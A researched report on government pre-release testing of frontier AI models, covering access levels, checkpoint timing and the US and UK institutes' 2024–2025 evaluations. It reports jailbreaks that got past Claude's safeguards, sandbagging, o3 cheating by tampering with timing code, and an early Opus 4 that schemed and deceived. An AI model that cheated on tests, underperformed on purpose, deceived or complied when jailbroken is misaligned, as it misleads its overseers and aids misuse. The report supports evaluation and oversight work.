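# Government access to frontier AI models before release: how deep it goes and when it starts

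## What testers can be given and at what stage of a model's life

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Since 2024, the leading American developers have let government scientists in the United States and Britain examine some of their models before public release, which is called pre-deployment access. The scientists look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyber-attacks or with chemical and biological weapons. They also try to defeat the safeguards that stop a model from giving harmful help. Companies take part voluntarily in both countries.

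How much testers can learn depends on what the company gives them and when. Pre-deployment access can mean three days with a nearly finished model and every safeguard running, or a month with a rougher version and the safeguards off.

### The American and British testers

The American tester is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which, according to NIST, followed from the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump ordered a change of vocabulary from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". The centre was renamed again soon afterwards, and NIST's official page about its work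 is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI is the more convenient name here because most of the testing on public record happened under it.

CAISI's job is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its budget is $10 million a year. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its reports, so it is hard for outsiders to judge its latest tests.

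Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has about eight times the money: it lists £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. By its own account, it grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and launched at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In the UK government's press release on the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers stressed weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The institute is a research body, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that no law lets it compel a company to share a model.

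### From pretraining to general release

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its developer starts with pretraining, which adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. After weeks or months, the model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. The developer then trains it to follow instructions, use tools and work through long problems, and usually to refuse requests that look harmful.

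Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they develop it. Two checkpoints saved a few weeks apart can behave quite differently. For example, the later one may be better at operating a computer or more likely to refuse requests. Saying that testers "had the model" therefore doesn't specify which checkpoint they had.

Developers can start using a model internally before its training ends. Their staff and systems put a promising checkpoint to work on coding or research, possibly before any outsider has seen it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak controls on internal use among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety.

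Eventually the developer settles on a launch candidate, the version it intends to release unless someone finds a problem. It combines the weights with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), filters for inputs and outputs, tools, and limits on use. The developer then releases the model, sometimes to selected partners first and to everyone some weeks later.

Government testing usually happens near the end of development, on a late checkpoint or the launch candidate, in the last days or weeks before general release. By then pretraining is over, and the developer's staff may have been using a version of the model for some time. The developer's own testing can start much earlier. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help them comply with the EU's AI Act, signatories run light checks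 throughout a model's life, which need not involve outsiders. They choose what triggers these checks, such as reaching a given amount of training compute or giving more users access. They must also complete a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market.

"Before release" is ambiguous when a company gives a model to partners before the public. Suppose a company's staff start using a model on 1 March, forty partner organisations on 1 April and the public on 1 May. Government testers who begin on 10 April are testing before release if "release" means the public launch, but by then the partners have had the model for nine days and the staff for forty. If the testers find something serious, the company can still hold back the public launch, but it can no longer prevent the partners' early use. The legal marker in the EU Code, placing a model on the market, is also ambiguous,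 since supplying a few paying partners in Europe could arguably count. To know what a test could still have changed, a reader needs to know when it began and when staff, partners and the public each got the model.

### Model, information and time

The timing of a test determines which version of the model is available, but not what testers can do with it. Published accounts describe that access in many different ways. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveys reports by companies and evaluators and separates access into three aspects: access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper covers outside evaluators in general, including private ones, but its distinctions also apply readily to governments.

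The terms for access to the model come from software testing. With **black-box access**, a tester sends inputs and sees outputs. The tester can then ask several hundred questions about making a pathogen more transmissible and grade the answers, or search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass the safeguards.

Testers who sample a model's answers can miss rare dangerous ones. If a model gives the key step of a dangerous procedure once in a thousand tries, a tester who collects a hundred answers has about a 90 per cent chance (0.999^100) of never seeing it. A determined attacker can ask more than a hundred times.

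**Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the model's internals, or the ability to fine-tune it, meaning to train it further on the tester's own examples. Testers may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. A tester can then write out a rare answer and calculate its probability instead of sampling until it appears. This doesn't replace sampling altogether, because it covers only one wording and the same step can be worded in many ways. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of compliance may be enough to remove a model's habit of refusing and reveal an ability that the refusals hid.

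**White-box access** lets testers see and change everything inside a model. For example, they can test for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. They can look for a pattern of internal activity associated with deliberate failure, suppress it, and see whether the score rises. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model. The evidence that it uncovers more comes from models whose weights anyone can download.

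The line between grey-box and white-box access is a bit arbitrary. In the paper's scheme, viewing the activity of a model's inner units is grey-box, but altering it is white-box. Fine-tuning on one's own data is grey-box, but it becomes white-box if one also supplies the loss function, the formula that defines what counts as an error during training.

Testers mostly have API access, which means they send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the model's weights. An API can be very restrictive, but a developer can also build one that returns log-probabilities or even some of the model's internal activity. Knowing that testers used an API is therefore not enough to tell how much they could see.

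### Refusals, filters and hidden reasoning

Black-box access ranges widely. At its most limited, a tester gets the model much as customers will get it. At the other end, a tester may get several checkpoints, a version without refusals, access without filters, and the model's full reasoning. Charnock and colleagues classify all of this as black-box access because the tester still only puts text in and gets text out.

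Those extras matter a great deal for measuring what a model can do. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, and the release version declines every question. The model scores zero, which shows that its refusals held up against those questions in that wording. But the tester learns almost nothing about the model's ability, which is what matters if someone later finds a jailbreak.

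A helpful-only model is one that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, so testers can measure its abilities without trained refusals getting in the way. Filters are usually separate programs and have to be removed separately, because they may still block a helpful-only model's useful answers. Once trained refusals and filters are both gone, a low score starts to indicate low ability. "Reduced-safeguard version" is a convenient but loose name for any model with some protections missing. It covers both a helpful-only model with no filters and the ordinary model with one filter switched off, which could give very different results.

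Even then, a wrong answer can have more than one cause. The chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers, may show whether the model tried and got the biology wrong or recognised the subject and was deliberately vague. Developers often hide this text or publish only a summary, which can leave out the sentence the tester needed. The raw text isn't proof by itself, since the written reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer, but it is still far better than guessing from the answer alone.

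Testers also need the version with safeguards to judge how well the safeguards work. They can run the same questions with safeguards on and off, and the difference between the two scores roughly measures how much the safeguards achieve. A company that reports only the score with safeguards on can make its model look safer than it will be once someone breaks the safeguards.

### What a tester is told, and for how long

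Charnock and colleagues sort information about a model into four kinds: its training data, its configuration in use, the company's own test results, and its safeguards. Testers can be given each kind in minimal, substantial or comprehensive form. For the company's test results, the minimal form may be a yes or no. For example, OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The comprehensive form would be the full reports and transcripts, which an outsider could use to judge the quality of the company's tests. For safeguards, the minimal form is a list of what exists, and the comprehensive form is the filters themselves, together with the company's rules on what its own employees may use.

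Some information is easy to provide and very useful to testers. For example, a tester who can read the system prompt may find that the model failed to answer because of a line in its instructions rather than a lack of ability.

Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less for testing. With so little time, testers run the tests they already have. If the software breaks or the model has trouble with an unfamiliar tool, there may be no time for a second run, and the score comes out too low. With more weeks, testers can build new tests for the particular model, repeat tests with noisy results and investigate odd ones.

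A company that wants to give testers a month without delaying its launch has to start them a month before release, on an earlier checkpoint. The model may then change while they work, so the version they examine may differ from the one the public gets. Starting later brings the tested version closer to the released one but leaves fewer days for testing. A company can avoid this tradeoff by finishing the model and then waiting to release it, though few like to, or by giving testers a late checkpoint for a short second look.

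Giving testers more of one thing can partly make up for giving them less of another. Log-probabilities, for example, let testers learn more from a short test because they reduce the number of samples needed. But extensive documentation is little use to someone with only four days, and some gaps can't be filled by other kinds of access. A black-box tester who has read all the company's documents can still miss a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off.

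### Three access levels and the 20-day benchmark

From these pieces Charnock and colleagues build three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, the company's statements about its own tests, how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days |
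| AL2 | Adds unfiltered fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities and filter responses | Adds tool configuration, sampling settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds full view and control of the internals, fine-tuning with a custom loss function and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

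They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant increase in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. They think AL2 is feasible for companies today.

AL1 is not a low bar, despite its label of "black-box model access and minimal information". Testers at this level get helpful-only versions, raw reasoning and four working weeks. The paper treats this as current "best practice", yet it gives examples of testers getting a week or less, and it found no company that had gone beyond 20 business days. Companies seem to have met only parts of the standard.

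The figure of 20 business days comes from the EU Code. Signatories commit to giving evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, as appropriate to the risk and the method, and the Code gives as an example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. Charnock and colleagues report the figure as an example in one passage but overstate it as a requirement in another. A company that gave less time would need to explain why, but it could argue that its case was unusual. Signing the Code is optional, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes, and the Code itself says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

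The provisions on depth are just as flexible. Evaluation teams are to have adequate access "including, as appropriate" the model's internal activity, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. The Code does not use the levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. Matching them to the Code's standards is the paper's own interpretation, and the paper acknowledges that others could read the text differently.

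An appendix to the Code extends these terms from a company's own teams to independent external evaluators. A company does not need external evaluators if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already qualified as a safe reference. It is also exempt if it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which matters to testers whose questions are sensitive. Evaluators need expertise, information security and a promise of confidentiality, but they do not need to be a government. A company could therefore satisfy the appendix in full with a private firm and never send a model to CAISI or UK AISI.

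## The 2024 US agreements and the tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

NIST announced CAISI's first voluntary agreements with developers on 29 August 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), as CAISI was then called. By the end of that year, US AISI and UK AISI had both been given early access to OpenAI's o1-preview, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1. They published long joint reports on the upgraded Sonnet and on o1, detailed enough to show what testers can do with an unreleased model in a short time.

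### What the memoranda promise

According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing and Evaluation*, each memorandum sets up a framework for US AISI to get access to the company's "major new models" before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also study together how to measure models' abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. US AISI, working closely with UK AISI, planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

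The US and British governments had already agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). UK AISI had also tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June.

The memoranda are not public, and the announcement specifies neither a minimum testing period nor the type of access. Under that description, testing could last three days or three months, and a company could provide a helpful-only model or the same filtered version that its customers get.

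NIST also does not define "major" or say who decides which models qualify. Anthropic seems to have interpreted the word broadly, since the model it shared that autumn was an upgrade that kept its predecessor's name.

The announcement also ties access to public release. If a company used a powerful model to speed up its own research but never released it, nothing in NIST's description would entitle the institute to see the model or learn that it exists. The agreements' unpublished text may cover internal use, but outsiders cannot check.

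### What a non-binding memorandum can do

Jackson describes the memoranda as not legally binding. A non-binding memorandum records what the two sides intend to do, but neither can enforce it in court. It can still let them settle in advance who contacts whom, how testers log in, how testers protect the company's secrets and when the company sees the results, so they don't have to negotiate all this in the busy weeks before a launch.

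If a company shares its model late, shares a version that refuses every question of interest to testers, or shares nothing, the institute can't use the memorandum to sue for access or impose a fine. It can complain or stop cooperating, though stopping would leave it with even less access. It also can't use the memorandum to delay a launch, whatever its testers find. Nothing forces the institute to test every model a company offers or to publish what it learns. Some memoranda of this kind contain a few binding clauses, often on confidentiality, but without the text, outsiders can't tell whether these do.

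Even so, the companies had reasons to cooperate. That week California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models with penalties for violations, which needed only the governor's approval. OpenAI had written to lawmakers with its concerns about the bill. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the federal agreement and said it was "important that this happens at the national level", in a statement that SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* quotes in full. Jackson takes the remark as a dig at the California bill.

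A company that would rather deal with one federal agency than with state laws has reason to make the voluntary arrangement work. It also gets free testing from people who may know things that its own staff don't. These incentives can weaken when the politics change, and by May 2026 the parties had renegotiated the memoranda.

President Biden's autumn 2024 national security memorandum on AI made the institute the government's main contact for testing models before and after release, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Energy and Commerce Departments Sign Pact to Evaluate AI Safety* (2024). The testing was voluntary, so companies could still refuse to provide a model.

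OpenAI put its agreement to use quickly. Its launch post for o1-preview on 12 September said that it had given both institutes early access to a "research version" of the model (OpenAI, 2024). The launch came two weeks after NIST's announcement, so the testers had at most two weeks unless their access began before the announcement. OpenAI called the early access an important first step towards a process for testing later models. The post contains no findings from the institutes.

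### How the testers worked

The reports on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on o1 follow the same plan. US AISI and UK AISI ran separate tests and compared their methods and results. In most of the tests, the model acted as an agent, working through a task in a series of actions. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task and the tools it could use. The model replied with an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and returned the result, and the cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. The tools included a Python interpreter, file editors and, for the hacking tasks, a program that takes compiled software apart.

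In their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI describe four steps within a "limited period" of access. They first ran draft versions of the tests on practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that might be lowering the model's performance. They then corrected prompts and environments, ran the full set of tests, and reviewed and wrote up the results, fixing a few more bugs during this last step.

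Neither report says how long the testing period was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released 54 days after NIST's announcement, so US AISI had at most 54 days with the model before release, unless it got access before the announcement. It may have had far less. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists published periods for later tests by private evaluators, which range from about a week for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to three weeks for GPT-5.

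US AISI tested hacking mainly with Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. In each challenge, the model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden string of characters called the "flag". The first human teams to solve them took under ten minutes on some challenges and many hours on others.

UK AISI had 47 challenges of the same type. It kept 32 of them private, which makes it less likely that the answers were in a model's training data. Experts graded these tasks by the skill they require. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience.

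The testers mostly score these challenges by Pass@10, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in ten attempts. Pass@1 is the model's average success rate on a single attempt.

A model's Pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, can be much higher than its success rate per attempt. If a model has a 10 per cent chance on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. On Cybench, o1 solved the cryptography challenge noisy-crc once in ten attempts and another, Permuted, ten times out of ten, yet both add the same amount to its Pass@10. Pass@10 is a sensible measure for an attacker who can see at once whether an attack worked and try again, but it overstates the chance of success when the first failure sets off an alarm.

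US AISI tested software and AI development skills with MLAgentBench, in which the model has to make a small machine-learning system better or faster. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 100 matches the best human result. UK AISI used its own tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning, and scored them by Pass@1.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
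|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (Pass@10) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI hacking tasks, non-expert level (Pass@10) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI hacking tasks, apprentice level (Pass@10) | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench (average score) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI machine learning | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| UK AISI general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

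The testers compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the June version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, though not every test included all three. When they tested o1, they added the upgraded Claude to the comparison models, and it was often the best of them. The two figures for o1 at apprentice level come from different parts of the same report.

### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released the upgraded model on 22 October 2024. The institutes published their report on 19 November, but they had given Anthropic their initial findings before the release. They tested the model's safeguards and its abilities in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development.

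The hacking scores gave little cause for alarm. On Cybench, the new model solved 13 of the 40 challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model. On UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks, it led by one task, solving five of 14 (36 per cent) against four (29 per cent).

UK AISI staff returned to three tasks the model had failed and gave it hints, or stepped in when it got stuck, to find out how much help it needed. In one task, it had to misdirect victims by corrupting a network's address records. It found all the devices on the network and drew up a correct plan, but couldn't carry it out even with help. In another, it repeatedly found two of three weaknesses in a system but made no progress on the third, which was cryptographic. A real attacker would also be working alongside the model, so these results are better evidence of the danger than a failure without help. But this kind of testing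 takes experts' time, and UK AISI did it for only these three tasks.

Only the US biology results are public, because UK AISI withheld its own from both reports. US AISI used five parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research, and compared the models with PhD-level biologists. With Python tools, Claude did slightly better than the experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. It roughly matched them at reading tables from research papers, but was clearly worse at planning cloning experiments, correcting laboratory protocols and interpreting figures.

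These questions are harmless, and a model with its refusals intact will normally answer them, so US AISI could measure laboratory skill without a helpful-only version. But the questions test nothing specific to weapons, as the institute acknowledges.

The safeguards did much worse. UK AISI reused, unchanged, a jailbreak it had written months earlier for the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the upgraded Claude complied with 78 per cent of requests on the first attempt and 98 per cent within five attempts. On a private set of questions about crime, which UK AISI had developed in consultation with the Home Office, the figures were 72 and 85 per cent.

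Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, which limits the harm. To check for this, UK AISI added the same jailbreak to difficult but harmless science questions, and the model's accuracy fell only from 60.6 to 60.1 per cent. A simple template for agents raised compliance with harmful multi-step tasks from 13 to 84 per cent.

US AISI used four attacks and graded the answers from 1 (useless) to 5 (exceptionally helpful). Without an attack, 98 per cent of answers scored 1. With any of the four attacks, at least half scored 4 or 5.

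The upgrade resisted one public attack better than its predecessor. Within 20 attempts, the June version complied with 53 per cent of requests and the new one with 19 per cent, although UK AISI calls that result exploratory. Overall, the institute judged that the safeguards it tested would not reliably stop a determined person.

A few days are enough to establish something like this, because the testers arrived with attacks ready to use and each success directly proves a weakness. Showing that a model can't do something is much harder, since a failure may only mean that the testers haven't yet found the right prompt or tool. Short access therefore suits tests of safeguards better than tests of the limits of a model's abilities.

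NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* specifies that the attacks beat the "built-in version" of the safeguards. A developer can also watch accounts for misuse and ban them, but the institutes didn't assess such measures.

Anthropic released the model after both institutes got past its safeguards. The model's modest ability scores made this less reckless, since a safeguard matters only as much as the abilities it restricts. The institutes don't report whether Anthropic changed anything in response. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, its own account of the model's testing, confirms the joint test in one sentence but gives no findings.

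According to an appendix to the joint report, US AISI also had a helpful-only version of the upgraded Claude, which it used to grade the answers to harmful requests because an ordinary model might have refused. The report mentions no capability test on the helpful-only version. The institute could apparently have asked it directly about weapons, so access may not have been the only obstacle to such a test. Limited time, limited staff or the terms of the agreement could also have been obstacles, or the institute could have run a test and decided not to publish it.

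### An early o1 with faulty tool calls

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their joint report on 18 December. They had again given the company their initial findings before release. They tested o1's abilities in cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development, but did not test its safeguards.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) write that they tested an early version of o1 without the full set of mitigations planned for the public version. They didn't test its safeguards. Such a test would have revealed little about the public version, though they don't give this as their reason for omitting it. The early version was a reduced-safeguard version in the loose sense, and they don't list which protections were missing. They also don't say whether they could read o1's raw chain of thought, which ChatGPT users saw only in summary.

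The early version had trouble using tools and formatting its output. An agent's software can run a command only if the model writes it in the expected form, so a formatting error can make the model seem less capable than it is. The testers rewrote their prompts and added simple mechanisms to help the agent recover from errors. When they ran the full set of tests, some faults remained, so they went back to the practice tasks, reduced the faults further and ran the full set again. All of this used time from the same limited period of access.

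Even after the second run, the testers warned that a version of o1 better optimised for tools might do better on many of the tests. The problem may have affected one result in particular. In a UK AISI task called Bugged Tools, the model has to give correct answers using tools that may be broken. o1 succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts, against 73 per cent for o1-preview and 72 per cent for the upgraded Claude. The report does not explain the gap. The early version's faults may have caused it, or o1 may have been bad at noticing broken tools. A later test on the released model could have settled the question.

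Other evidence also suggests that the scores are too low. Each Cybench attempt ended after 100 messages, and o1 was still solving new challenges after the other models had mostly levelled off, so a higher limit might have helped o1 in particular. The testers also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and UK AISI tried only one agent design.

In the biology tests, o1 scored below human experts on 33 questions about cloning experiments when it answered once, but matched them when US AISI took its most frequent answer over 20 tries. The institute didn't repeat this for the 600 questions on DNA and protein sequences because of the cost. It rewrote some of those questions without answer choices, and scores generally fell. Many of o1's mistakes on the rewritten questions were tiny, such as giving the length of a DNA fragment as 380 when the answer was 379.

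The clearest sign of progress was on Cybench, where o1 solved 45 per cent of the challenges (18 tasks) and the best comparison models solved 35 per cent (14 tasks). o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. Its lead was smaller by Pass@1, at about 35 per cent to 30 per cent.

With only 40 tasks, the standard error on each Pass@10 score is about eight percentage points. Every model faced the same tasks, so the tasks on which they differed are more informative. Each of the two best comparison models differed from o1 on four challenges, and o1 solved all four. If the models were equally good, o1 would win all four by chance one time in 16, so the result suggests that o1 is better but doesn't establish it.

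On UK AISI's tasks, by contrast, the upgraded Claude did better than o1, solving 90 per cent at non-expert level to o1's 79 per cent. At apprentice level, the report's summary gives both models 46 per cent, but the detailed results give o1 36 per cent, and so does NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

The higher figure is more likely to be correct, because the report lists 13 tasks at this level and six out of 13 is 46 per cent, while no whole number of tasks out of 13 gives 36 per cent. The lower figure is also o1's score on apprentice-level tasks in finding vulnerabilities, so somebody may have copied it from there by mistake. If the higher figure is right, o1 equalled Claude at apprentice level; otherwise it fell behind. UK AISI treats most of the differences between o1 and the best comparison models as within the margin of error.

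The government testers could also call on experts whom a private evaluator would struggle to hire. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were and where the model was strong or weak. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

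### How far the results can be trusted

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the model under test in the first report and a comparison for o1 in the second, and its scores differed between the two. Its Cybench score rose from 32.5 to 35 per cent, a difference of one task. On apprentice-level tasks, its score rose from 36 to 46 per cent, with 14 tasks in the first report and 13 in the second. Its MLAgentBench score fell from 57 to 49 per cent, even though US AISI had raised the limit on messages from 60 to 100 per attempt.

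The same model's scores moved by up to ten points within a couple of months, and most of the gaps between o1 and its rivals are no bigger than that. The scores may have moved because the institutes adjusted their agents and some of their tasks between the two tests, or because models vary from run to run.

The published scores may also not apply to the models that were released. The institutes warn in both reports that an updated version might give different results. If OpenAI fixed o1's tool calls before release, the public got a more capable agent than the one the institutes measured, and the scores may understate what it could do. The extra mitigations would have made some of o1's abilities harder for customers to reach, so the scores may also overstate how easily an ordinary user could make it do harmful things.

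Both reports open with a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The disclaimer is accurate, though it also partly reflects a government agency's caution about seeming to endorse a product. Judging whether a release is safe requires knowing who is likely to misuse the model, how much it adds to what they can already do, and which protections outside the model might stop them. The institutes measured only abilities in a few domains and Claude's built-in safeguards. Under the memoranda, the decision to release a model remained with the company.

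The public had even less information when the models came out. The system card that OpenAI (2024) published with o1, its report on the model's safety testing, has one sentence about the institutes' work on "a version of the o1 model" and leaves out their results. The institutes' findings became public 13 days after the release of o1 and four weeks after the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The second disclaimer is that testing time was limited. The institutes write that they could have reached clearer conclusions with a longer testing period, more resources, more agent designs and monitoring of the model in real use. They expected users, who have months to experiment, to find techniques that a short test had missed and, in Claude's case, better ways around the safeguards. After the Claude test, they announced plans for more extensive tests of released models, which the agreements allow, but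 the results would come too late to inform the decision to release.

UK AISI listed gaps in its testing of o1 that more time might have filled. It ran no automated tests of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access. Only two of its hacking tasks required expert skill, and none required the skill of a state's hackers. It also wanted to try other agent designs and to have experts work with o1 by hand, as they had with Claude. It wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities in the time it had.

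## Tests of early checkpoints and safeguards in 2025

After the 2024 tests, the institutes complained mainly about lack of time. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave them much more access, including to early checkpoints, unfinished safeguards and models with the protections removed. The work on safeguards went on for months, but tests of the models themselves seem to have stayed short. UK AISI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for only a week before its launch.

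### Checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April 2025. In the models' system card, OpenAI (2025) writes that outside assessors received early checkpoints of both models as well as the launch candidates, and that US AISI (as CAISI was still called) and UK AISI had early access to "these versions". Both institutes tested abilities in cybersecurity and biology. UK AISI also tested chemistry, autonomy (roughly, how well a model carries out long tasks without human help) and an early version of the safeguards. OpenAI mentions no safeguard test by US AISI.

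This was better than the arrangement for o1, when the institutes had to work around an early version's faulty tool calls. Testers who have both a checkpoint and a launch candidate can fix their software on the checkpoint, then run the full tests on the version that the public will get. OpenAI gives no dates for the institutes' tests of o3, so it is unknown whether they worked this way.

The card does give a length of 15 days for METR's work. In a survey about o3 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI also reported the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release. It chose "more than two weeks" over "more than three weeks". OpenAI had listed both institutes among the evaluators, so by this answer neither had more than three weeks of continuous access, or 15 business days, compared with the 20 in the EU Code.

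According to the same answers, outside evaluators could use o3 with its filters off, as well as a helpful-only or base model (one that has had only pretraining). They could send more queries than ordinary customers, but the number was still capped. OpenAI answered for all its evaluators together, so it isn't clear which kinds of access the institutes had.

Evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release results, and OpenAI had the final say over what went into its system cards. The institutes may have had different terms. Still, the card summarises the findings of METR and other private evaluators but lists only which subjects the institutes tested.

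METR's findings show that access to a checkpoint can still leave many questions about a model's safety unanswered. According to OpenAI's summary, METR caught o3 cheating in about 1 per cent of its attempts, for instance by tampering with the code that timed its work. METR saw no sign of sandbagging, but warned that it might not be visible in the model's outputs. It also thought that testing a fully trained model could support only limited assurances about safety, and that stronger ones might require testing during development.

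### Testing abilities and testing safeguards

UK AISI tested both o3's abilities and its safeguards, and the two kinds of test need different access. A test of abilities measures what someone could do with the model once its protections are gone.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a test of this sort that Anthropic ran on the two models. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The average score was 25 per cent without Claude, 42 per cent with Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent with Opus 4, which is about 2.5 times the score without Claude.

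Anthropic had decided beforehand that a factor of up to 2.8 was acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant extra risk. Opus 4's factor was below 2.8, but both scores had margins of 13 percentage points, so Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the need for stronger protections.

For a test like this, evaluators want a helpful-only version of the model with no filters, so it hardly matters whether the company has finished its safeguards. They also want tools, many queries and enough time to learn how to get the model's best work.

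A safeguard test checks whether someone can get dangerous help from the system that customers will use, so testers need the model, its filters and the account monitoring in close to their final form. Anthropic acknowledges in the same card that Opus 4 can be jailbroken "with effort" and that the company relies mainly on protections outside the model. Jailbreaking the model alone would therefore show little about how hard the product is to misuse.

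A helpful-only version is useful here too, because its answers give testers a yardstick for how much real help a jailbroken answer contains.

Tests of safeguards and tests of abilities are also best done at different times. Safeguard testing is most useful early, while the safeguards are still prototypes and companies can redesign them more easily, but a favourable result no longer applies once the company changes the filters. Abilities depend on the model's weights, so testing a late checkpoint usually measures them better.

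### Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1

The two institutes tested Opus 4's abilities in cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before its release in May 2025. Anthropic does not specify which snapshot, or checkpoint, they tested.

The choice of snapshot could have affected the results. Anthropic ran its own tests on several snapshots of each Claude 4 model, some helpful-only and some with ordinary safety training. Some snapshots did better on weapons-related tests, and others on hacking or autonomy. For its internal decision, Anthropic compiled all the snapshots' scores in one report and weighed the abilities of the release candidates and the trends during training. An outside tester with a single snapshot can't compare scores across snapshots or see trends during training, and may get a snapshot that is weak in the area under test.

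An early snapshot can also look worse than the final model. Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies deception by AI models, tested an early version of Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even for use inside Anthropic. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour and attributed most of it to a fault that made the model too obedient to harmful system prompts. It largely fixed the fault later in training, partly by restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out.

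Anthropic received Apollo's result while it could still change the model, which is the main argument for early access. But it had no results from the same tests on the final Opus 4, and inferred from its own similar tests that the problem was mostly gone. Retesting by Apollo would have provided better evidence.

Anthropic also gives its pre-deployment testing partners the weapons results it keeps out of public documents. It wrote that the institutes "will also receive" a lightly redacted copy of its capabilities report. The future tense suggests that they didn't have this report during testing.

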